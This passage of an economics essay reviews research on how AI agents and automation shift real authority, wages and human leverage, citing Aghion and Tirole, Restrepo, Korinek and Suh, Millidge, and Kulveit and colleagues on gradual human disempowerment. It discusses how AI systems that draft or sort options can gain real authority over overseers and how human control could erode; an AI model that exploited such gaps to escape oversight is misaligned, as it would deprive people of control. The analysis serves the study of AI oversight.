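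They also find that a subordinate who is often informed gains by helping the boss learn more only if the two want nearly the same things, because the subordinate usually gets their own way with an uninformed boss. Unger and Narayanan's white box agents would partly avoid this problem, because the designer, not the subordinate, decides what the system must disclose.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who lets projects start without approval but can stop them later at a cost, which is roughly what a halt order allows. Suppose stopping costs $3 million, and the right project is worth either $1 million or $10 million more than the one under way. The principal will step in only if the difference is $10 million. Aghion and Tirole compare this to the impeachment of a president. Even when stopping is worth the cost, the principal first has to find out that something is wrong.

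An uninformed principal can also refuse each proposal until the agent proves that the proposal is harmless. This works if the principal can check the proof easily. A release review could use the same rule by making developers prove that a model is safe, but it would fail if they offered only assurances that the reviewers could not check.

People who have formal authority without real authority may still be blamed when things go wrong. Fortune reports Narayanan's warning that workers could end up in a "moral crumple zone", where the person nominally in charge is blamed for the failure of a system they could not see into or control. He thinks design can prevent this. Aghion and Tirole noted that legal specialists increasingly wanted liability to reflect real authority, so that directors with fewer activities to oversee would be more liable for them. Such a rule would protect the manager with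 ten agents, but the law would still have to specify who is liable for the 380 unwanted projects.

### When the AI draws up the options

An informed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can choose any project. A manager who picks from a list of five options written by an AI system has less freedom. They may study all five carefully and still miss a sixth that the system left out.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI models. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers keep the final sign-off. The vendor has already trained the model towards its own idea of safe and honest behaviour. The firm that buys access can write instructions and design workflows, but it cannot change that training. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for this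 arrangement, in which a firm hands judgement to a system whose limits another company has set.

In Park's model, the vendor's training leaves a fixed budget for how far instructions can move the recommendations. Suppose that the system, asked neutrally, recommends option B with probability p. To make it favour option A instead, a firm needs a budget of at least

−½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 if p is 90 percent, 1.61 if it is 99 percent, and 2.76 if it is 99.9 percent. The stronger the system's initial preference, the harder it is for the firm to reverse.

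Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after its alignment training, on 20 business decisions with two options each. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. The commercial models were at least as rigid. In a second set of tests, the models ranked a company's stakeholders, and alignment training changed whose interests they put first.

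The comparison between the two Llamas is the best evidence because it isolates the effect of the training. For the commercial models, Park had to infer the vendor's influence from their behaviour. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a real manager can ignore a recommendation or change vendors. Still, a manager with little time to study a decision is likely to follow the recommendation, and then the vendor has influenced the result without formal authority in the firm. That influence can be useful, for instance if it stops a model from giving a customer the dangerous recommendation they want. It is a form of human control, but it is exercised by people who work for the vendor and whom the firm's owners did not appoint.

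### Automation that moves decisions upwards

Automation can also strengthen the people at the top. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) models a firm such as Ford, in which an executive oversees an established petrol-car division and a new electric-car division. An investment decision will help one division at the expense of the other. The manager of the new division knows more about its prospects but is biased towards it. The executive can let the manager decide, or can decide alone with less information.

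Automated tasks in the model produce the same output however well their division is doing. The more automated tasks the new division has, the less the firm loses if the executive misjudges the division's prospects, and the less the executive needs the manager's knowledge. As the capacity for automation grows, firms move decisions from middle managers to executives. Middle managers lose authority because the firm has automated the tasks below them, even though it hasn't automated their own work.

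In one example, a manager cares 40 percent as much about the petrol division's profit as about the electric division's. Losses are measured on a scale where 1 is what a division loses when its productivity is low instead of high. Without automation, the firm's expected loss from imperfect decisions is 0.197 if the manager decides and 0.208 if the executive does, so the executive delegates. Once the firm can automate more than half of one division's tasks, the executive does better by deciding alone. The advantage is small, though. At 60 percent, the expected loss is 0.1048 if the executive decides and 0.1054 if the manager does.

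This supports the ownership view only for automation like the machines in the model, which carry out tasks predictably and have no information that the executive lacks. An AI agent that studied the car market and recommended how much to invest would have the manager's role in this model and, like the manager, would know things the executive doesn't. Dogan and colleagues also find that more automation leaves the executive with more decisions to make and makes the manager's reports less informative.

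### Owning the capital

For the economy as a whole, the ownership view is that people can live off the profits and stay in charge without working if they own the companies, the data centres and the AI systems. Beren Millidge argues against this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, peacefully in many countries, even though factories, railways and canals needed huge investments that should have favoured people who already had capital.

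Part of the argument is about shares of wealth. Much of the growth in a new economy goes to newcomers, and investors cannot buy a slice of everything because index funds mostly hold established firms. If newcomers keep just 1 percent of the value in each round of growth, and the old owners never win it back, the old owners' share shrinks geometrically, halving about every 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of the value. If they kept exactly half each time, they would have less than 1 percent left after seven rounds.

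People as a whole would lose their share in this way only if the newcomers were AI systems that owned property and invested it for themselves. A commenter on the post objects that the law gives AI systems no property rights. If the newcomers are human founders, ownership only passes from some people to others, as it did from landowners to industrialists.

Millidge's other argument is harder to answer because it applies even if people own everything. Investors already have little control over the companies they own. Managers focus on one company and know far more about it, while investors spread their money and attention over many and can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI systems that ran companies would be faster and better informed than human managers, in industries that investors understood even less. Practical control could pass to the AI systems long before people's share of the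 capital had shrunk. Aghion and Tirole add that when several partners share the returns, each has less reason to acquire information that benefits them all. Under plausible assumptions about the effort or expense involved, this gives the agent working for them more real authority.

Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. But wealth is different from control, and Millidge agrees that people might live far better than today while losing control over the future. The post's remedy also relies on decision rights. It recommends that people keep a monopoly on long-term planning, and that regulators require a human in the loop, or at least AI systems that people can audit and control. Millidge therefore agrees with *AI as Normal Technology* on more than the post's title suggests. Both support rules about what AI systems may do, and Millidge mainly objects to relying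 on ownership without them.

### Close alignment and rare vetoes

Another reader of Millidge's post replies that strong alignment would solve the problem. If AI systems were fully devoted to their owners' aims, the owners would have no conflict of interest with the systems that manage their companies. They would also be at no information disadvantage to other AI systems, because their own would be just as well informed. Aristocrats in 1800 would have been in a similar position if the share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer had matched their share of the capital.

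Aghion and Tirole's model supports this reply. If the ten agents in the table agreed with the manager 95 percent of the time instead of 60, about 95 percent of the results would match the manager's choice, even though the manager would still study only one proposal in twenty. That is more than the 80 percent the manager got by studying half of a less aligned agent's proposals.

The manager also has to know that the agreement is this close. The manager could find out by checking a random sample of 50 proposals, which should contain about 20 disagreements if the agents agree with the manager 60 percent of the time, and two or three if they agree 95 percent. This assumes the manager can judge a proposal correctly after studying it, which is often difficult. A random sample is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If one proposal in a thousand would ruin the firm, a sample of 50 has about a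 one in twenty chance of including such a proposal.

AI systems also have to be aligned with the right people, and adapt when those people change their minds. Park's results are discouraging on both points, since the trained models reflected priorities the vendor had set and were slow to adapt to new circumstances. And if every AI system served its owner perfectly, control would be as unequal as ownership.

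The other reply to Millidge is that people can keep control with very few vetoes. Boards seldom dismiss chief executives, but chief executives know that their boards can. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior knows what the subordinates are doing and chooses not to intervene. An outsider who counted vetoes could not tell this superior from an ignorant one. The count would also miss projects that subordinates never proposed because they expected a refusal.

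A few vetoes can prevent much of the loss from bad proposals if they block the most expensive ones. Suppose that 390 of the 400 unwanted proposals from the ten agents would cost the firm $1,000 each, and the other ten would cost $100,000 each. A manager who studies 50 proposals at random will prevent about 5 percent of the total loss. If something directs the manager to 50 that include nine of the ten expensive ones, the same amount of work will prevent about two thirds of it.

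*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests stricter control over actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than over drafting an email. It suggests more oversight for work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, than for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The paper also proposes building agents that ask a person when an instruction is ambiguous, because a small misunderstanding can otherwise pass unchallenged through a long chain of agents.

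All these methods depend on sorting the proposals before a person sees them. If an AI system does the sorting, it in effect chooses which proposals the manager sees, and so gains some real authority. A firm can reduce this risk by sorting on features that people can check for themselves, such as how much money is at stake, but it will miss harmful proposals that look cheap and routine.

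## The case that human leverage is temporary

The O-ring and weak-link models explain why a task that only people can do well becomes valuable, but they assume that machines can't do the task. Some economists who work with the same kind of model drop that assumption. They expect machines to take over the valuable tasks eventually, and some of them think the tasks' value will speed this up.

### Two premises and two kinds of work

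In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to work and pay in the long run under two assumptions. The first is that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. The second is that total compute, though limited at any moment, keeps growing without end.

The AGI premise makes automation possible but not necessarily worthwhile, since a task may need so much compute that a firm does better to leave it to a person. But the premise does cover physical work, in which AI controls machinery, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He treats the human touch as needing extra compute, possibly a very large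 but still finite amount.

He then divides work into two kinds. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. Otherwise, the task is supplementary. For example, an economy can't keep growing on a fixed supply of energy unless energy becomes ever more expensive, but it probably can keep growing with a fixed number of novels.

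### Why machines end up doing every bottleneck task

Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on every bottleneck task, though people may keep some supplementary tasks to themselves. In his model, output grows without limit as compute grows, because even spreading compute evenly over all tasks would make output grow in proportion to it. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount they could do would be fixed, because the number of people is fixed. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of doing a little more of the task would then rise without limit. The value of compute does not rise in the same way, because its supply keeps growing. Eventually, having a machine do the task is worth more than it costs.

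For example, suppose the compute needed to replicate an hour of some kind of work costs $1,000. Firms will leave that work to people as long as an hour of it is worth less than $1,000. An hour of bottleneck work will eventually be worth more, and firms will then automate it. The value of an hour of supplementary work may level off at $600, in which case people will keep doing it permanently.

Restrepo argues that this is compatible with the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, even if AI and people are like two trading countries, because the principle never required both sides to specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the small country specialises and the large one produces both goods, because the small one cannot supply enough.

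Suppose again that the firm releases analyses in batches of a hundred, and each batch needs one approval. The person can approve eight batches a day. An AI system takes an hour to produce a batch and three minutes to approve one. The firm then adds more AI systems.

| | One AI system | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses released in a day with the person | 800 | 7,657 | 76,229 |
| Analyses released in a day without the person | 762 | 7,619 | 76,190 |
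| Approvals the person does | all | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Output the person adds | 4.8 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |

The person only ever does approvals, in line with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. But the person can do only eight a day and the firm soon needs more, so the AI systems do most of the approving too. The person's work then saves the AI systems 24 minutes a day, enough for about 38 analyses, however large the firm becomes. If AI systems couldn't approve anything, the firm could never release more than 800 analyses a day, and it would release none without the person.

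### What people add once machines do the bottlenecks

In the O-ring formula, the contributions of people and machines multiply, so output is zero if people do nothing. Restrepo shows that once machines do all the bottleneck work, the contributions add up instead. If everyone has the same skill and machines supply it too, output is

A × (Q + H × c)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the number of people, c is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work one person can do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People who do only supplementary work add a separate amount, which is always less than the compute needed to replace them would produce.

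Wages therefore cannot exceed A × c, the value of the compute that would replace the worker. Similarly, the firm in the approvals example would not pay the person more than the price of the AI time they saved. People in supplementary work earn less than this limit. In Restrepo's account, nobody automates their tasks because so many people are available to do them that wages are too low to justify using the compute.

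The ceiling stays where it is while compute and output keep growing, so the labour share falls towards zero. It can be no higher than

H × c / (Q + H × c)

Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. All the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, as many as a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. At the higher estimate, 8 billion people supply 8 × 10^27 operations a second, so once machines supply 10^30, people's share is less than 1 percent. Restrepo cites an estimate that machines could one day supply 10^54. Brain operations are only a stand-in for c, and if software can do a person's work with fewer operations than a brain uses, people's share falls sooner.

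Other models of full automation give a similar result. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed several strands of growth theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production robustly lowers the labour share and raises growth.

Wages need not fall when labour's share of income falls. Restrepo shows that, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. They could always work separately without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy would pay them at least what that output is worth. The argument fails if workers also need land or energy that AI-run firms compete for. Some groups can also earn less even if workers' total earnings rise.

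Restrepo concludes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." In his additive economy, the labour share is the fraction of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working, leaving aside any disruption while machines took over. If workers earned 1 percent of national income, a general strike would cut output by about 1 percent, even if they were all much richer than today. If people still did a bottleneck task, a strike could stop nearly everything. People could also lose leverage as savers. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, an economy close to full automation may still have human jobs but no longer use workers' savings to pay for more automation.

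### Which tasks people would keep

Restrepo's examples of likely bottlenecks include food and energy production, logistics, science, decision making, national security and policing. His examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and judicial work. He says these lists are only illustrative and that the boundary will depend on what future people want. If the lists are roughly right, people may keep some tasks indefinitely, but growth would not depend on them, and machines would do most of the work of running and defending society.

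People could still do a little bottleneck work alongside the machines, but this would not give them much influence. In the example with a hundred AI systems, the person approves eight batches a day and has no say over the other 754.

A task can be supplementary rather than a bottleneck and still give people control. An economy can probably keep growing without adding more and more judges, for example, but a judge can stop a project worth billions. If the tasks that matter most for control are supplementary, people could keep them without slowing growth much. Restrepo's model can't be used to predict whether they would. It assumes that the economy uses people and compute in whatever way produces the most output, so a judge's decision to stop a profitable project would count only as a loss.

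### The lead over the machine

The ten-task example can separate a task's leverage from the bargaining power of the person who does it. Nine machines of quality 0.99 did nine of the tasks, and a person did the tenth at the same quality. Now suppose that a machine becomes able to do the tenth task as well, at a quality of *m*. Keeping the person then adds

0.914 × (0.99 − *m*)

to output. If the machine's quality is 0.95, keeping the person adds only 0.037, and if it reaches 0.99, keeping the person adds nothing. Beyond that, the person makes the product worse.

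The 0.914 is the combined quality of the other nine tasks. It measures the tenth task's leverage, which stays the same when a machine takes over that task. But the person's bargaining power depends on the part in brackets, which is their lead over the machine. If an output of 1 is worth one dollar, the firm will pay the person at most 3.7 cents more than it would pay for a machine of quality 0.95.

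Better machines in the other nine tasks do make a given lead more valuable, and this part of the O-ring argument holds. With nine machines of quality 0.90, the same four-point lead would be worth only 0.015. But the progress that improves the other nine machines will probably improve the tenth too, and a person with no lead over the tenth machine gains nothing from leverage.

Whether people lose their lead gradually or suddenly depends on what limits automation. Restrepo considers two extremes. If the algorithms already exist but compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the compute. Workers move gradually to their other tasks, and their wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as somebody finds out how, and employment in it drops at once. Workers who lose their last unautomated task take an immediate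 pay cut, because their pay had included a premium for a skill no machine had. In the ten-task example, a new machine of quality 0.95 would immediately cut what the person adds from 0.90 to 0.037.

Restrepo expects large but temporary wage premiums for workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do. These workers may therefore earn the most shortly before they lose their bargaining power. A rise in their pay would be consistent with their leverage lasting or being about to end.

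### Why well-paid tasks attract automation

The simplest reason to expect machines to catch up is that firms save more by automating expensive work. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham recounts how the economist Philip Trammell pointed out to her that somebody has an incentive to automate human work as long as wages are significant. Economists call this endogenous automation, because the pace of automation depends on wages instead of being fixed from outside. The labour share could then fall even if tasks can become complex without limit. This undermined Nottingham's hope that people could keep taking on ever more complex tasks, perhaps by using AI to make themselves more capable.

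Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025) provides historical evidence for one version of this argument. It studies rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, which can come from union contracts, licensing rules or bargaining. Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour in another job but gets $27 under a union contract, and a machine could do the work for $24. Automating saves the firm $3 an hour but costs the economy $4, because a machine costing $24 an hour frees up a worker whose time is worth only $20 elsewhere.

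They measured how often this happened using American data from 1980 to 2016. They first compared wage changes within groups of similar workers. In the groups most exposed to automation, the largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, as one would expect if automation removed the better-paid jobs. They then estimated the rents in different jobs from pay differences between industries and occupations, how much wages fell after people lost a job, and how rarely people quit. On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives. The loss of this extra pay accounted for one-fifth of the relative wage decline in the exposed groups.

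They also estimate that the loss of rents offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains over the period, because firms had automated work that people could have done at a lower true cost.

This evidence is more about bargaining power than scarcity. Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude high pay for specialised skills from their definition of rents, so their results do not establish that firms target surgeons or engineers for being scarce. The data also cover industrial robots and office software, not AI agents. But the results suggest that workers who use their bargaining power to raise their pay give employers more reason to replace them. The same could happen to union members who win a say over how their firm uses AI, if that say makes them more expensive to employ.

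Falling wages can slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, which reduces the saving from further automation. This can protect human tasks, but only by lowering the pay of the people who do them. The paper finds that firms still automate too much, because each firm bears only part of the loss in demand when its former workers have less to spend.

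### How complex is human work?

Nottingham's hope depends partly on how complex human tasks can become. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work down into very small tasks and measure each one's complexity by the compute a machine needs to do it. In their model, machines can do more complex tasks as compute grows. If complexity has no limit, some tasks are always left for people, and wages may rise forever. If it has a limit, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

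Economists who expect people to keep finding work often point to the new tasks that technology creates. Korinek and Suh reply that these are mostly new combinations of old ones. Writing instructions for an AI system was a new job, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. Machines that can do each of these tasks may soon be able to combine them.

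In their model, wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. In one example, there is ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of the tasks, and then fall by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do 91 percent, an hour of work earns no more than the machine that could replace it. Only people can do the remaining 9 percent, about the same share as in Amodei's remark, but so many displaced workers have moved into these tasks that labour is no longer scarce.

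More capital delays the collapse in wages. With a hundred times as much capital as labour, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 99 percent of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's simulation values and no limit on complexity, if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 9 percent each year, wages grow by 18 percent a year, the fastest possible rate. If they take over more than 18 percent each year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. In this model, the share of tasks left to humans does not by itself determine whether the people who do them are valuable.

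In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines take 20 years to learn every task, wages rise a little at first and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of the work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new capital to make labour scarce again. In that case, a sudden loss of leverage might not be permanent. But Korinek and Suh also find that if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce even when there is no limit to how complex tasks can be.

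### Jobs reserved for people

A society can also decide to keep some jobs human after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible.

They calculate how a government could make wages grow as fast as possible. In the scenario where machines learn everything in 20 years, it would let automation run freely until about the fourteenth year and then slow it down. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost 100 percent of what it could have produced.

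Most of this cost comes from holding back a large part of the economy to keep wages up. A society that only wanted to keep control could reserve fewer jobs. Reserving the work of judges would cost little if it is supplementary, as Restrepo suggests, though employing a few thousand judges would not support anyone else's wages. Reserving decision making, which he lists as a bottleneck, would be harder. If people kept all of it, the value of each additional decision would rise without limit as the economy grew. The gain from letting machines take over would rise too, putting more pressure on the law every year.

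Reserving jobs for humans can also lose its justification. Korinek and Suh mention that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might be hard to defend leaving cases to people who make more mistakes. Nottingham objects to giving up growth so that people who already hold jobs can collect rents. That objection applies more to reserving work to protect wages than to reserving it to protect control, since human control can benefit people other than those who do the work. But reserving the work protects control only if the human judges decide the cases themselves. If they sign judgments that an AI system has written, they keep their jobs and formal authority but may not control the outcomes.

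### Work that people want from people

Some critics reject the premise that compute can replace every kind of work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter, give the example of athletes, whose work matters to spectators because a human is struggling to do it. But they accept that this barely changes his main results. Growth can continue without people if AI does enough tasks to keep output rising, even if humans still do some work, such as competing in sports.

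Demand for human work could still keep the labour share high, as Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) explains. The essay gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human-made goods. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But the more machine-made goods someone has, the less another one is worth. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 12 percent when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

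The essay nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, partly because AI will keep inventing competing goods, which is also the reason behind Trammell's Coca-Cola comparison. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses and yurts and spend nearly all their income on songs, but people went on to invent cars and smartphones. Human services also take up customers' time, and customers give up more by spending it that way as the alternatives improve. And people may keep spending on things like weapons, lawyers and marketing, whose value depends on having more than a rival.

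These arguments seem plausible, though nobody has yet lived in an economy where being human is a worker's only advantage. Whether they are right matters less for control than for pay. If nearly all income went to singers and athletes, they would be rich and hard to replace, but their work would not include deciding what the machines do. They could threaten to stop performing, but production would continue even if people lost something they valued.

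### Physical work and checking

Bara (2025) argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that physical tasks could remain human for much longer than mental ones. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often need far more computation for things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, than for things people find hard, such as mathematics. If automating some physical bottleneck takes infinite compute, or if total compute stops growing before machines can do the task, people keep the task and a positive share of income.

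Bara's own example shows how much depends on these conditions. In it, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, and compute grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years, when the labour share is about half, and the physical work after about 92 years, when the share falls to zero. The example assumes a workforce of only about half a million people. With a few billion, machines would take over the physical work about 45 years later. The numbers are rough, but as long as the compute requirement is finite, even a very large one only postpones Restrepo's result.

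During those decades, people would have a lot of leverage in the strict sense, since the economy could not grow freely without their physical work. But they would be building, repairing and carrying things while machines did the planning and nearly all the other mental work. Workers could win good pay and might be able to stop production by striking. They could use that threat to demand a say, but they would still have to judge plans they had not made.

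*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives human judgement a more central place, replying to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed". It argues that if firms use more and more AI agents without enough human oversight, they will produce work that only looks useful, which will reduce the economy's capital. People would therefore have to move up to setting aims, verifying results and taking on liability.

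This is a good reason to want people in those roles, but Restrepo could answer that verification is work, so by his first premise machines can learn to do it. The argument for human verifiers holds only if people contribute something to verification that compute cannot. Liability may be one example, because a court can fine or imprison a person. Setting aims may be another, since people are the authority on what they want, but a machine might learn to predict what they want well enough that firms stop asking. A shortage of people who can check AI's work would also give firms a strong incentive to automate the checking.

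### A limit without a date

Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up, but not when it gets there. For machines to go from 10^21 operations a second to 10^30, compute has to grow a billionfold. By his figures, compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace billionfold growth would take 81 years. Korinek and Suh note that the compute used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If the world's total compute grew that fast, billionfold growth would take about 15 years.

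Thompson and colleagues think automation could be slow. Chip performance per dollar used to improve by about 48 percent a year, but from 2008 to 2013 it improved by only 8 percent a year. If efficiency stops improving, more compute will require proportionally more money. They also cite a study estimating that, for many tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute grows slowly, the economy could even settle into a stable state short of full automation.

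Thompson and colleagues also question whether growth can depend on compute and labour alone, since materials such as rare earths may run short. A shortage would limit growth but not necessarily help workers. In Korinek and Suh's simulation with a scarce resource that accounts for a tenth of production, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce.

If human leverage lasts for several decades, people have time to use it to win rights that could outlast it. Workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do could, for example, bargain for seats on company boards or press for laws that require human approval of certain decisions. They would have to act while their employers still needed them, and the rent evidence suggests that any demand that made them more expensive to employ would also give employers a reason to replace them sooner.

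## The case that people lose influence as they are needed less

Workers can win board seats or legal protections while employers still need them, but they may not be able to keep those rights once employers no longer do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that votes, strikes and laws work as well as they do partly because economies and states need people's labour and thought. As AI removes that need, people could permanently lose their influence, even if no AI system tries to take power.

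### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees it. They argue that people secure this partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Farmers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, which they spend on things they want, so production follows human wants without anyone planning it. A government that wants tax revenue needs people educated enough to earn, and soldiers may refuse to fire on the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people get more of their influence from being needed than from deliberate acts, and that they overlook this because they have never seen a society that didn't need them.

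The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken once AI can do the work. A strike doesn't hurt a firm that has no human workers, and a boycott hurts less if people account for less of the spending. The fourth is that AI systems would be better than people at doing harmful things that are already rewarded. Media companies, for example, already test and adjust their products to make them more addictive, and AI could find people's weaknesses faster. Ideologies that ruined the communities that held them have also tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideologies going without human followers.

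The fifth claim is that losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win rules that let them replace more people. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The sixth claim is that if these systems drift far enough from what people want, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may never recover it.

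Competition drives the loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to firms that hand decisions to AI, because AI systems decide faster, can work without rest and are cheap to copy. States face the same pressure from rival states. Narayanan and Kapoor predict the opposite for firms, arguing that poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. Both predictions could be right at different times. Suppose close review costs a firm $10 million a year and prevents errors that would cost it $15 million. The firm gains by keeping the review. If better AI cuts the cost of those errors to $5 million, the firm gains by dropping the review, even if the remaining errors do another $20 million of damage to other people.

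Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability, and much of their evidence is historical comparison. Their argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is almost true by definition for the influence people have because they are needed. It is less obvious for voting, since citizens of a modern democracy don't need a job to vote.

### Has labour's share been stable?

Kulveit and colleagues cite two US statistics to show how much today's economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and they write that labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

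Current official data do not fit the second figure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in nonfarm businesses received 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 with a share below half.

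AI is unlikely to have caused most of the fall. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve official Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before current AI systems existed. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes, and older kinds of automation may have contributed. AI could have added to the latest drop, but the figures don't isolate its effect. Over the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose 2.2 percent while hourly pay, adjusted for prices, fell 0.1 percent. Better technology, rising prices and weaker bargaining power could each help explain that gap.

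The economy still depends heavily on people, so a weaker form of the premise still holds. But if the labour share can fall this far for reasons other than AI, it is a poor measure of how much influence people are losing to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.

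### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Workers could easily lose relative influence while their wages rise. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while total wages double. If workers started with 55 percent of income, they end with 11 percent. Each worker earns twice as much, but firms that once earned most of their money by serving workers now earn most of it elsewhere. Restrepo describes the limiting case, in which labour's share of income falls to zero without workers becoming poorer.

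Who does the rest of the spending depends on who owns the capital. If people own all of it, the money still belongs to people, though perhaps to far fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make more of the spending decisions whoever owns the capital, and they say some systems might effectively own themselves. Eventually almost all activity could go into things like building computers for purposes no human chose.

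In their political and cultural examples, too, some things improve while people have little influence. A state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, but its citizens might find it harder to understand or change what it does. Their cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whom now produce and share more of their traditional art than ever but have little influence on the countries around them.

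Good wages would therefore not be evidence that people were keeping control, and they might not last. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario like Korinek and Suh's, in which wages eventually collapse. People could then be unable to afford land and energy, as Noah Smith feared. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were nearly free, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

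### States that live on AI revenue

Some governments already have little need for their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AGI would put governments and companies in a similar position. They would get their income from AI and lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago argues that AGI is more like coal or oil than the plough or the steam engine, because only very rich organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it.

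Some evidence supports the political half of the comparison. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes, citing research by Michael Ross, that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. The economic half is weaker. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, but most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live comfortably. A ruler with plenty of oil money can pay people well and still not let them choose the government, which is close to relative disempowerment.

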